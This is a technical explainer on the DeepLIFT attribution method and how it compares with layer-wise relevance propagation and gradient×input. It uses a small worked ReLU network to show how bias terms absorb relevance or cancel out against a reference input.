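# DeepLIFT: explaining a network's output as a difference from a reference output

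## The problem: dividing one output among many inputs

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. A neural network is a program that takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and computes one or more output numbers, such as a score for "cat". To use DeepLIFT, the user picks a second input, called the reference input, as a neutral point of comparison. DeepLIFT takes the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on the reference input, and divides it among the input numbers, so that each pixel gets a share.

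Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside, Anna Shcherbina and Anshul Kundaje of Stanford University introduced DeepLIFT in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016). Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje revised it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), chiefly by adding the option to treat positive and negative contributions separately.

The method grew out of work on DNA. Cells with nearly the same DNA behave differently because regulatory proteins bind to it and control which genes are active. According to Shrikumar's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable machine learning for scientific discovery in regulatory genomics* (2020), over 90% of disease-associated mutations disrupt this control without changing the gene sequences. A network can learn to predict regulatory activity from the string of DNA letters, but biologists also need to know which letters the prediction depended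 on. The 2016 paper applied DeepLIFT to small photographs and to artificial 200-letter DNA sequences, in which a network had to detect whether two short patterns occurred together. The first example in kundajelab's *DeepLIFT* software uses a mode named "DeepLIFT_GenomicsDefault". Geneticists still use descendants of the method. The 2026 study *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* applies one, DeepLIFT/SHAP, to find which letters drove a network's prediction of how accessible a stretch of DNA is.

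### Units and the two passes

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a learned constant, the weight, and adds up the products. It then adds one more learned constant, the bias term, which has nothing to do with prejudice or with bias in the statistical sense. Most units finish by applying a fixed function to the total, the activation function. The one that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into zero. For a unit with n inputs the whole computation is

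a = ReLU(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The result, a, is the unit's activation. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, explain a negative bias term as a threshold. In their toy classifier, the "human" unit has a bias term of −9, or a threshold of 9. Its weighted sum is about 19.5, so its activation is about 10.5. The "dog" unit's weighted sum is below its threshold of 5, so the ReLU sets its activation to zero. The bias term will matter later because it is the same for every input, whereas a weight multiplies a value that came from the input.

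A very small network is enough to show most of what DeepLIFT does:

y = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − 2·x2 + 1) + 5

The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the output. The first hidden unit, h1, has weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1. The second, h2, has weights 1 and −2 and a bias of 1. The output unit takes in h1 with weight 2 and h2 with weight −1, adds a bias of 5, and applies no activation function.

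A forward pass runs the network by computing the hidden units from the inputs, then the output from the hidden units. With x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, the first hidden unit is ReLU(3 + 1 − 1) = 3 and the second is ReLU(3 − 2 + 1) = 2. The output is 2·3 − 2 + 5 = 9.

A backward pass carries a quantity through the same connections in the opposite direction, from the output to the inputs. In training, its most familiar use, that quantity is the derivative, the rate at which the final value changes when one number earlier in the network changes very slightly. The derivative for an input is a sum over all paths from that input to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its activation functions. A ReLU has slope 1 when its total is positive and 0 when its total is negative. At the input (3, 1) both hidden units are on, so only the weights count. For x1 the two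 paths give 1·2 and 1·(−1), which sum to 1. For x2 they give 1·2 and (−2)·(−1), which sum to 4.

These two derivatives together form the gradient. Computing it this way is fast because a single backward pass gives a number for every input. An alternative is to blank out the inputs one at a time and watch the output, but this takes a new forward pass for each input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) reports that such methods can take hours for a single image.

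### What an attribution score claims

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one per input, each giving that input's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline input. A positive score means that the input pushed the output up, and a negative score means that it pushed the output down. For images, people usually display the scores as a heatmap over the picture. The scores describe only the network. A high score for a letter of DNA means that the network's output depended on that letter, but it doesn't show whether a protein binds there in a living cell. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that this makes attribution methods hard to test, because a strange heatmap may come from a bad method or from a faithful method applied to a bad network.

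The word "contribution" can mean two things. The first is how fast, and in which direction, the output would move if an input changed slightly, which the gradient measures. In the example network, a small increase in x2 raises the output four times as much as the same increase in x1. The second is how much of the network's actual output is due to each input. The gradient is of limited help here because it describes the effect of a hypothetical change, and doesn't determine how much of the 9 is due to x1 being 3 and how much to x2 being 1.

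Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to distinguish local from global scores. Suppose a model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments as C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The local scores are the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. If the person has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, the predicted capital is $115,000. The global scores are the amounts each investment contributes to that total, $105,000 and $10,000, so the first investment ranks higher. Both rankings are correct for the same model, but Ancona and colleagues argue that an explanation usually calls for global scores.

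In a network with ReLUs, the answers to the questions can differ even more. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so a small change in x would not affect the output. Yet x is the only input, and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

The same confusion turns up in experiments. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained a ReLU network on 2,000 simulated cases with a known formula, in which three of the four inputs entered the sum with a coefficient of 1. The gradient for each of these three inputs was consistently close to 1, whatever the input's value. That is the correct slope, but it is not how much the input added to the output. One of the three, for example, had an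 average value of 2 and so added 2 on average, counting from zero. Other researchers had found that popular attribution methods often disagree about which inputs matter most. Koenen and Wright attributed this mainly to the methods measuring different things, rather than to some being worse than others. Their experiments cover only tabular data, but the difference between an input's slope and its contribution is arithmetic and does not depend on the kind of data.

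### Three other methods

Papers often compare DeepLIFT with three closely related methods. All three use derivatives or some kind of backward pass, and are meant to answer the second question, what produced the output.

*Gradient×input* multiplies each input by the output's derivative with respect to it. For an input xᵢ and output y the score is

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ.

Ancona and colleagues trace the method to the 2016 DeepLIFT paper and say that its first purpose was to make heatmaps sharper.

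*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the output value itself, which it treats as an amount of "relevance", and passes that amount backward layer by layer. Each unit k splits its relevance Rₖ among the units that feed it in proportion to their weighted activations, and unit i collects what it receives from every unit above it:

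Rᵢ = Σₖ Rₖ · (aᵢ·wᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕ·wₕₖ).

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢₖ is the weight from i to k, and the sum over h runs over all units that feed k. In some versions of the rule, the bias terms also receive a share of the relevance.

*Integrated gradients* is the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. It takes a reference input x⁰, moves in a straight line from there to the actual input x, averages the gradient over all the points on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the input in question has travelled. With f for the function that the network computes,

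Rᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x⁰ + α·(x − x⁰))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, between 20 and 300 by Sundararajan and colleagues' account, each of which costs a gradient computation.

Koenen and Wright group these methods by the reference input they use for comparison. Gradient×input and the basic form of LRP always use an input of zero, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT let the user choose.

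### Why 9 rather than 4

Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when people blame an event on a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Explaining a network's output calls for a similar comparison, but an input can't be absent because it must have some value. A reference input is therefore used to represent absence. In the example network, the reference will be (0, 0).

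DeepLIFT therefore needs a second forward pass, with the reference as input. The first hidden unit gives ReLU(0 + 0 − 1) = 0 and the second gives ReLU(0 − 0 + 1) = 1, so the output is 2·0 − 1 + 5 = 4. The values 0 and 1 are the hidden units' reference activations, and 4 is the network's reference output. The two runs compare as follows.

| Quantity | Actual input (3, 1) | Reference input (0, 0) |
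|---|---|---|
| Total in first hidden unit, x1 + x2 − 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Activation h1, after the ReLU | 3 | 0 |
| Total in second hidden unit, x1 − 2·x2 + 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Activation h2, after the ReLU | 2 | 1 |
| Output y = 2·h1 − h2 + 5 | 9 | 4 |

The second hidden unit is on in both runs. The first is off at the reference and on at the actual input, so its total crosses the bend in the ReLU, and its activation rises by only 3 while its total rises by 4.

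To ask "why 9?" is to ask for a division of the whole output. Some of that output owes nothing to the inputs: with x1 and x2 both at zero the network still puts out 4, and only the bias terms can have produced it. DeepLIFT answers a narrower question, why the output is 9 rather than 4, and so it has 5 to divide between x1 and x2. (That the output unit's bias term is also 5 is a coincidence. It is present in both runs and cancels when one output is subtracted from the other.)

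Shrikumar and colleagues require the shares to add up to the difference between the output and its reference value. They call this property summation-to-delta, where delta stands for the difference. A share can be negative, which means that the input lowered the output relative to its reference value. The documentation for kundajelab's software warns users not to read a negative score as a sign that an input is unimportant. Unimportant inputs have scores near zero.

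## How bias terms take a share of the relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is based on a conservation principle, under which each unit passes down exactly as much relevance as it receives. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electrical circuit, where as much current leaves each junction as enters it. If the principle held down to the inputs, the scores of x1 and x2 in the example network would add up to the output, 9. Under the basic LRP rule, they add up to 7 because the bias terms receive the other 2.

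### The part that reaches no input

Versions of LRP differ in whether a unit's bias term gets a share of its relevance. In the basic rule it does. Write zₖ for the total in unit k before the activation function, so that zₖ = Σᵢ aᵢ·wᵢₖ + bₖ. Unit i then receives

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢ·wᵢₖ / zₖ.

Adding this up over all the units that feed k gives

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · (zₖ − bₖ) / zₖ = Rₖ · (1 − bₖ/zₖ).

The fraction bₖ/zₖ of the unit's relevance therefore goes to none of its inputs. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, treat the bias as the weight on an extra unit whose activation is always 1. This unit receives a share of the relevance like any other, but it has no inputs to pass that share to. Relevance is still conserved if the sum includes these extra units. A heatmap shows only the network's inputs, however, and the sum of their scores differs from the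 output by the relevance assigned to the biases, an effect called bias absorption.

In the example network, with x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, the relevance moves down as follows.

| Unit | Relevance | Terms of its total | Passed to units below | Left with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 9 | 6 − 2 + 5 = 9 | 6 to h1, −2 to h2 | 5 |
| h1 | 6 | 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 | 6 to x1, 2 to x2 | −2 |
| h2 | −2 | 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 | −3 to x1, 2 to x2 | −1 |

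Input x1 gets 6 − 3 = 3, x2 gets 2 + 2 = 4, and the biases get 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. A bias can also increase the relevance that the inputs receive instead of absorbing some of it. In the row for h1, the bias is negative and the total is positive, so the bias gets −2 and the inputs together get 8, which is more than h1's relevance of 6.

Most implementations of LRP add a small number, ε, to the size of the denominator so that it never reaches zero. Like the biases, ε absorbs some of the relevance. According to Arras and colleagues, this loss matters most where a unit's weighted inputs are weak or contradict one another. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, add that some of the loss can be useful, because a larger ε absorbs more relevance and leaves only the strongest scores on the heatmap. They also describe a network that uses a photograph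 and a few patient details to judge whether a skin lesion is malignant. For the three patients they discuss, the LRP scores did not add up to the prediction, which they had expected because of the biases.

### Leaving the bias out of the denominator

One fix is to divide by the sum of the weighted inputs alone, Σᵢ aᵢ·wᵢₖ, so that the fractions add up to 1 and all the relevance reaches the inputs. In the example, the output unit's weighted inputs are 6 and −2, which sum to 4. Unit h1 gets 6/4 of the relevance of 9, or 13.5, and h2 gets −2/4, or −4.5. At h1 the weighted inputs are 3 and 1, so x1 receives 10.125 and x2 receives 3.375. At h2 they are 3 and −2, which sum to 1, so x1 receives 3 × (−4.5) = −13.5 and x2 receives −2 × (−4.5) = 9.

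The final scores are −3.375 for x1 and 12.375 for x2. They sum to 9, as intended, but the negative score for x1 wrongly implies that x1 lowered the output. Setting x1 to 0 and leaving x2 at 1 lowers the output from 9 to 5, and the derivative for x1 is also positive. The repair divides the biases' part of the output between the inputs rather than removing it, in proportions unrelated to the biases.

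The sign flips because the denominator is small. Without the bias of 1, the denominator at h2 falls from 2 to 1. The weighted inputs nearly cancel, so each is large compared with their sum, and x1 takes three times the relevance that the unit had. A small change in x2 shows that this effect grows as the inputs come closer to cancelling.

| x2 (with x1 = 3) | Output | Scores of x1 and x2, bias left out | Scores of x1 and x2, bias included |
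|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9.0 | −3.4 and 12.4 | 3 and 4.0 |
| 1.4 | 10.6 | −25.3 and 35.9 | 3 and 5.6 |
| 1.6 | 11.4 | 29.7 and −18.3 | 3 and 6.4 |

Between x2 = 1.4 and x2 = 1.6, the output rises by less than one, while the score of x1 jumps by 55 and changes sign. At x2 = 1.5, the weighted inputs of h2 sum to zero, so the rule divides by zero.

Cancellation can cause trouble with the bias included, too. In very deep networks, Koenen and Wright warn, large positive and negative terms can magnify the scores layer after layer until they strain the computer's number format. The α-β rule, another version of LRP, avoids this by handling the positive and negative terms separately, so that they never cancel. With α = 1 and β = 0 it uses only the positive ones. For activations that are zero or more, this amounts to keeping only the positive weights:

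Rᵢ = Σₖ Rₖ · (aᵢ·wᵢₖ⁺ / Σₕ aₕ·wₕₖ⁺),

where wᵢₖ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Montavon and colleagues write the rule in this form, without a bias, and their sample code sets the biases to zero for this step.

On the example network, the scores are 6.75 for x1 and 2.25 for x2. They sum to 9, and both have the correct sign. However, the rule ignores h2 because the output unit gives it a negative weight, so the scores don't reflect that x2 raises the output partly by lowering h2.

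Programmers have also interpreted the α-β rule differently when handling biases. To validate innsight, their R package, Koenen and Wright compared it with several Python packages on 1,600 randomly initialised networks. For LRP, most results agreed to within about one millionth. The large disagreements occurred only with the package innvestigate, under the α-β rule, in networks with biases.

Koenen and Wright reduced the problem to a single unit with an input of 1, a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25, so the output is 0.75. With α = 1, innsight gives the input a score of 0.75 and innvestigate gives it 1. In innsight, the positive terms exclude a negative bias, so the input receives all the relevance. They think innvestigate includes the −0.25 in the positive denominator anyway, which makes the score (1/0.75) × 0.75 = 1. Either convention can be defended, but switching from innsight to innvestigate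 would raise the input's relevance by a third for the same network, input and rule.

### Why LRP gives the same scores as gradient×input

The basic rule's scores for the example, 3 and 4, are also the gradient×input scores, since the derivatives for x1 and x2 are 1 and 4 and the inputs are 3 and 1. The scores match because LRP with the bias in the denominator reduces to gradient×input when the activation functions are ReLUs. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in 2016, working down from the output one layer at a time.

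The claim is that every unit i has relevance Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂y/∂aᵢ, its activation times the output's derivative with respect to that activation. This is true of the output unit, whose relevance is y and whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. (If the network ends in a sigmoid or softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, Shrikumar and colleagues start from the logit, the score before that last step.) Now suppose that the claim is true of every unit k in some layer. A unit i in the layer below then collects

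Rᵢ = Σₖ (aᵢ·wᵢₖ / zₖ) · aₖ · ∂y/∂aₖ = aᵢ · Σₖ wᵢₖ · (aₖ/zₖ) · ∂y/∂aₖ.

For a ReLU, the ratio aₖ/zₖ is 1 when the total is positive and 0 when it is negative, which matches the ReLU's slope in each case. The sum on the right is therefore the one that an ordinary backward pass computes for ∂y/∂aᵢ, so the claim also holds for the layer below. At the input layer, the claim becomes Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ, which is gradient×input.

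The proof depends on including the bias in the denominator, so that zₖ matches the activation aₖ supplied by the layer above and the two cancel. Without the bias, they don't cancel, so small denominators remain in the final scores. The equivalence is also useful in practice because gradient×input involves no division. It gives the result that LRP approaches as ε shrinks to zero, without the numerical problems that ε prevents.

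Ancona and colleagues extended the result to any activation function f. They showed that basic LRP is equivalent to a backward pass that uses f(z)/z instead of the slope of f at every unit, followed by multiplication by the input. If f(0) = 0, as with ReLU and the S-shaped function tanh, this ratio is a secant slope, which is the change in the function's output between 0 and z divided by the change in its input.

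The sigmoid equals 0.5 at z = 0, so f(z)/z can be far from the true slope when z is close to zero. At z = 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues tested LRP on networks that recognise handwritten digits. They found that it failed to produce meaningful scores when the activation function was a sigmoid or a softplus, a smoothed ReLU that is also above zero at z = 0. They suspect the cause is these very large ratios, which would concentrate the relevance on a few pixels.

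The same proof gives the relevance that each bias absorbs in a ReLU network. A bias acts like the weight on a unit whose activation is 1, so its relevance is bₖ · ∂y/∂zₖ. In the example, the three biases are 5, −1 and 1, the derivatives are 1, 2 and −1, and the products are 5, −2 and −1, as in the table above.

Another way to see the total of 2 is to write out what the network computes while both hidden units are on:

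y = 2·(x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − 2·x2 + 1) + 5 = x1 + 4·x2 + 2.

The biases account for the constant in this formula, which changes when a hidden unit switches on or off. Near (0, 0), where h1 is off, the network computes −x1 + 2·x2 + 4, so the constant is 4. A user therefore can't work out one correction and subtract it from every explanation.

### When LRP and DeepLIFT agree

LRP in effect measures each activation function's slope from zero, whereas DeepLIFT measures it from the unit's value on the reference input. The two methods give the same result if those reference values are zero. According to Ancona and colleagues, this happens when the reference input is all zeros, the network has no biases, and every activation function satisfies f(0) = 0. Each unit in the first hidden layer then has a total input of zero and so an activation of zero, and the same happens in each later layer.

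Koenen and Wright leave out the condition on biases when they summarise this result, but the result doesn't hold without it. The example network has a reference of zero and uses only ReLUs, yet its LRP scores sum to 7 while DeepLIFT's must sum to 5. Shrikumar and colleagues note that biases are often not zero in practice, and they attribute DeepLIFT's better results in their 2016 comparisons to this. Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of the biases, however. DeepLIFT also behaves differently where an activation function is flat, which could account for some of the improvement.

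### How large the gap is in a real image classifier

Large networks have constants in more places than the example does. Many contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard range and then usually add a learned shift. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) expresses the shortfall of LRP as a sum of the amounts absorbed at each layer, and includes these shifts among the constants, along with the ordinary biases.

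MambaLIFT's developers measured the shortfall in two sizes of VMamba, an image classifier that reads a picture as sequences of patches along four scan directions. They compared gradient×input, MambaLRP (a version of LRP for this family of networks) and their own MambaLIFT, which builds on DeepLIFT. For each of 1,000 photographs, they added up the input scores, took the gap between that sum and the quantity the method is supposed to explain, and divided the gap by the size of that quantity. They summarized the results as medians.

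| Method | Quantity explained | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | Logit of the predicted class | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| MambaLRP | Logit of the predicted class | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| MambaLIFT | That logit minus its average over four reference images | 0.00000012 | 0.00000018 |

For a logit of 10, a gap of 0.31 means that the scores sum to about 6.9 or 13.1. Kakati and Puhan caution against using the table to rank the methods. Each figure compares a method with its own target, and the constants drop out of MambaLIFT's target when one logit is subtracted from another. VMamba is also a hard case for MambaLRP. MambaLRP's developers had evaluated it on a network with fewer such constants, because that network's normalisation layers add no shift and it lacks one type of block that VMamba has.

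Biases probably don't explain all of the gap for gradient×input. VMamba multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and gradient×input miscounts such products even when there is no bias. For y = a·b, the derivatives are b and a, so each score is a·b and they sum to twice the output. MambaLRP avoids this kind of double counting by treating some of the multiplied quantities as constants. Its gaps of 0.31 and 0.19 are therefore the better guide to how much relevance the biases absorb, though they still depend on MambaLRP's other conventions.

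Scores can also be wrong when their sum is nearly perfect. Kakati and Puhan planted four faults in their own program to test whether their checks would catch them. One fault was a wrong derivative for an activation function, which the program uses only when a unit's value is the same on the input and the reference. This fault left the sums intact, but a separate check caught it by moving the reference very close to the input and comparing the result with the ordinary gradient.

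### Other ways to deal with the constant

One remedy is to report the biases' scores along with the inputs'. In the example, the inputs score 3 and 4 and the biases score 5, −2 and −1, for a total of 9. Nothing is lost or distorted, but this adds one score for every unit with a bias, and none of the added scores belongs to a pixel or a letter of DNA.

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, go further and pass the biases' part on to the inputs. They observe that biases noticeably affect whether a network's predictions are correct, so an explanation that ignores them is incomplete. Their algorithm, bias back-propagation, starts at the output layer, attributes each layer's bias to the units that feed it, and combines the result with the bias of the layer below. Together with the gradient, it recovers the network's full local formula, including both the weights and the constant.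 However, splitting the constant among the inputs requires a convention. In x1 + 4·x2 + 2, the 2 stays the same as x1 and x2 vary within the region where this formula holds, so the formula alone doesn't determine how much of the 2 belongs to x1.

Another option is to train a network without biases. If a ReLU network has no biases, f(t·x) = t·f(x) for any t ≥ 0, so doubling every input doubles the output. Montavon and colleagues show that gradient×input scores then sum exactly to the output. This also follows from the formula for bias absorption, since every bₖ is zero. For networks that people intend to explain with LRP, they recommend a milder restriction, forcing the biases to be zero or negative during training. Negative biases keep more units switched off, and Montavon and colleagues expect this to make the relevance at each layer easier to separate.

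This remedy doesn't help with a network that is already trained, and it limits what a new one can compute, because every ReLU then has a threshold of zero. For example, a bias-free network whose only input is x cannot compute 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises to 1 and then stays flat, because the network's output at x = 2 must be twice its output at x = 1. A bias-free network must also output zero for every class when all its inputs are zero.

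Another option is to set the constant aside and explain only the rest. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) does this for networks that generate images from text. It uses circuit tracing, a technique for mapping how interpretable features inside a network build on one another. To explain why a feature is active, the method holds the main nonlinear parts of the network at the values they take on the current input. The feature's total, before its activation function, is then a sum of contributions from earlier features and from the input, plus a constant. The constant includes biases, normalisation shifts, the fixed part of the attention layers (which move information between positions) and small rounding corrections. The method subtracts this constant from the total, and the remaining contributions sum exactly to what is left. Removing weak connections afterwards, to make the map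 readable, raises the average relative error of the sum by about four percentage points.

The method replaces parts of the network with simpler imitations. Mazur and colleagues leave one group of fixed terms, the imitations' errors, out of the constant and keep them as separate entries to see how good the imitations are. They could have grouped the imitations' biases with the errors instead. That would be mathematically equivalent, but the errors would no longer measure only what the imitations had missed.

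The constant in this scheme changes from prompt to prompt because the attention layers behave differently on each one. The example network has the same limitation. Its local formula is x1 + 4·x2 + 2, so setting the constant aside leaves 9 − 2 = 7 to divide between x1 and x2. But at (0, 0) this formula gives 2, while the network's actual output is 4.

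## Subtracting the reference: why the bias cancels and what remains of it

DeepLIFT runs the network on both the actual input and the reference input, then subtracts the reference activation from the actual activation at every unit. It therefore doesn't have to extend the local formula to the reference input.

### The cancellation, line by line

Take a unit's total before the activation function. The two runs use the same weights and the same bias, so the totals are

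z = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b

z⁰ = w1·x1⁰ + … + wn·xn⁰ + b,

where the raised zero marks values from the reference run. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

z − z⁰ = w1·(x1 − x1⁰) + … + wn·(xn − xn⁰) + (b − b).

With Δ for a difference-from-reference, this is

Δz = w1·Δx1 + … + wn·Δxn.

Each term on the right involves exactly one input, and no other terms remain, so Shrikumar and colleagues set the contribution of input i to wᵢ·Δxᵢ. They call this the Linear rule.

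In the first hidden unit of the example, the total rises by 4, from −1 to 3, with x1 contributing 1·3 = 3 and x2 contributing 1·1 = 1. In the second, x1 contributes 3 and x2 contributes −2, so the total rises by 1. At the output unit, h1 has risen by 3 and h2 by 1, so they contribute 2·3 = 6 and −1·1 = −1. The three biases do not appear in any of these sums.

The rule also involves no division. At x2 = 1.5, where LRP without the bias breaks down, the linear rule gives h2 contributions of 3 and −3, which correctly sum to its change of zero.

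A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at every position of an image or a DNA sequence, and adds the same bias each time. The total at position p is zₚ = Σⱼ wⱼ·xₚ₊ⱼ + b, so subtracting the reference total gives Δzₚ = Σⱼ wⱼ·Δxₚ₊ⱼ. One bias can enter thousands of totals, and it cancels in each.

Batch normalisation works similarly in a trained network. The layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift s:

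y = g·(x − μ)/σ + s.

After training, μ and σ are stored constants, so the layer is a linear function of x with weight g/σ, and Δy = (g/σ)·Δx. The stored mean cancels along with the shift. Cancelling the mean can matter more than cancelling ordinary biases. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) count such stored averages as implicit biases and observe that they are often much larger than the explicit ones in practical networks.

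Layer normalisation also ends with a learned shift, which cancels. However, it computes its mean and standard deviation from the activations it is normalising, so these differ between the two runs, and its scaling step needs its own rule.

### When the two runs use different constants

The term b − b is zero only if both runs use the same b. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units on each forward pass, breaks this condition. If it removed h2 from the reference run, the reference output would be 5 instead of 4, even though the reference input and the weights were the same.

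Batch normalisation causes a similar problem if it is still in training mode, where it uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. If the actual input and the reference go through in different batches with the same standard deviation but different means, their difference becomes (g/σ)·(Δx − Δμ). The extra term, Δμ, comes partly from the other examples in the batches. Users therefore need to put the network in evaluation mode, which turns dropout off and makes batch normalisation use fixed, stored statistics.

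A shift that the network computes from its input can differ between the two runs, even in evaluation mode. Some image generators compute the shift of a normalisation layer from the text prompt. If the prompt changes, then Δz = Σᵢ wᵢ·Δxᵢ + Δb, and the backward pass must propagate Δb to the parts of the prompt that produced it, or the scores will not sum to the difference in output.

### Summation-to-delta

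Let t be any unit in the network, and let x1, …, xn be a set of earlier units that are together necessary and sufficient to compute t. Summation-to-delta requires that their contributions satisfy

C1 + C2 + … + Cn = Δt.

In the example, t is the output and Δt is 9 − 4 = 5. The hidden units are one such set, with contributions of 6 and −1. The inputs are another, with DeepLIFT scores of 1.5 and 3.5 under the standard rule for ReLUs, which a later section explains. The contributions in each set sum to 5. The word "necessary" excludes a set containing both layers, which would count the difference twice and give 10.

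The reference output remains in the explanation as a starting value. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) writes DeepLIFT's explanation as the reference output plus one term per input. In the example, this is 9 = 4 + 1.5 + 3.5.

Subtracting 4 from the final output alone would not produce these scores. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) consider that shortcut for LRP in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*. A user could build a reference value into the last layer's bias, but the explanation would stay essentially the same except for the unexplained part. Lowering the example's output bias from 5 to 1 makes the network output 5 at (3, 1) and 0 at (0, 0). LRP still gives the inputs 3 and 4, and the biases now absorb −2. DeepLIFT gives the inputs 1.5 and 3.5 because it also compares the two runs inside the network, where h1 was off in one and on in the other.

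### What remains of the biases

DeepLIFT assigns biases no share of the difference from the reference output, but they still influence the scores.

The effect of the biases remains in the reference output. That output comes entirely from the biases when the reference input is all zeros, and otherwise reflects both the biases and the reference input.

This hidden part can be essential in real classifiers. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) reports that removing the biases destroys the performance of most modern image classifiers, and that all the networks sensitive to the removal use batch normalisation. However, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) found in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that networks built without biases lost surprisingly little accuracy in two application areas. A DeepLIFT heatmap doesn't show how much a network depends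 on its biases. If the output unit of the example had a bias of 500 instead of 5, the scores would still be 1.5 and 3.5. In a classifier, a bias like that could decide which class wins, so the reference output is worth reading along with the scores.

Biases also influence the scores, because they set where each ReLU switches on. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10, which outputs 0 until x passes 10. At x = 10.1 its output is 0.1. Gradient×input gives 10.1 to x and −10 to the bias there, but gives zero to both at x = 9.9. DeepLIFT, with a reference of zero, gives x a score of 0 at 9.9 and 0.1 at 10.1, so the score doesn't jump. The bias receives no score in either case, but without it x would have scored 10.1 instead of 0.1.

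Changing the biases of the example network one at a time shows which ones affect the scores. The LRP scores of the inputs are 3 and 4 in every row.

| Change | Output at (3, 1) | Output at (0, 0) | Difference | DeepLIFT scores of x1 and x2 | Biases' share in LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4 | 5 | 1.5 and 3.5 | 2 |
| Output bias from 5 to 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 and 3.5 | 3 |
| Bias of h2 from 1 to 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 1.5 and 3.5 | 1 |
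| Bias of h1 from −1 to 0 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 3 and 4 | 4 |

The output bias adds the same amount to both runs, so it cancels in the difference. The bias of h2 also cancels, since h2 is on in both runs. The bias of h1 does not cancel. In the reference run it makes the total −1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so it has no effect on the output. In the actual run it lowers h1 by 1 and the output by 2. The difference is therefore 5 instead of 7, and the inputs' scores fall in proportion to what they contributed to h1, by 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. In general, a hidden bias has no influence on the scores as long as the activation function is a straight line between the unit's two totals.

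Srinivas and Fleuret criticise gradient methods for ignoring biases. In a network w1·ReLU(w0·x + b0) + b1, the gradient stays the same when b0 changes slightly or b1 changes by any amount. DeepLIFT's scores don't depend on b1 either, but they do depend on b0 when the unit is off in one run and on in the other, as h1 is here.

### Why LRP's biases get 2 when the reference output is 4

Both numbers are the biases' total contribution, but at different inputs. At (3, 1) the contributions are 5, −2 and −1, which sum to 2. At (0, 0) h1 is off, so its bias contributes nothing, and the total is 5 + 0 − 1 = 4.

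The two totals differ by the −2 from h1's bias, which contributes only when h1 is on. LRP assigns 7 to the inputs and −2 to the bias. DeepLIFT includes the −2 in the inputs' scores, so they total 5. If no ReLU changed state between the reference and the actual input, the two totals would be equal.

### Whether the subtraction changes the question

DeepLIFT explains why an output of 9 is 5 more than a reference output of 4, so a user who asked why the output is 9 could fairly object that it answers a different question. Srinivas and Fleuret object to baselines because the scores then depend on which baseline the user picks, and they prefer to give credit to the biases directly. Their example is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which outputs 1 at x = 2. Their method assigns the whole output to the outer constant and nothing to x, while DeepLIFT, with a reference of zero, assigns all of it to x.

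Their answer correctly describes the formula that applies at x = 2, since the function is flat there and equal to its constant. But the same constant is present at x = 0, so it can't by itself explain why the output is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0.

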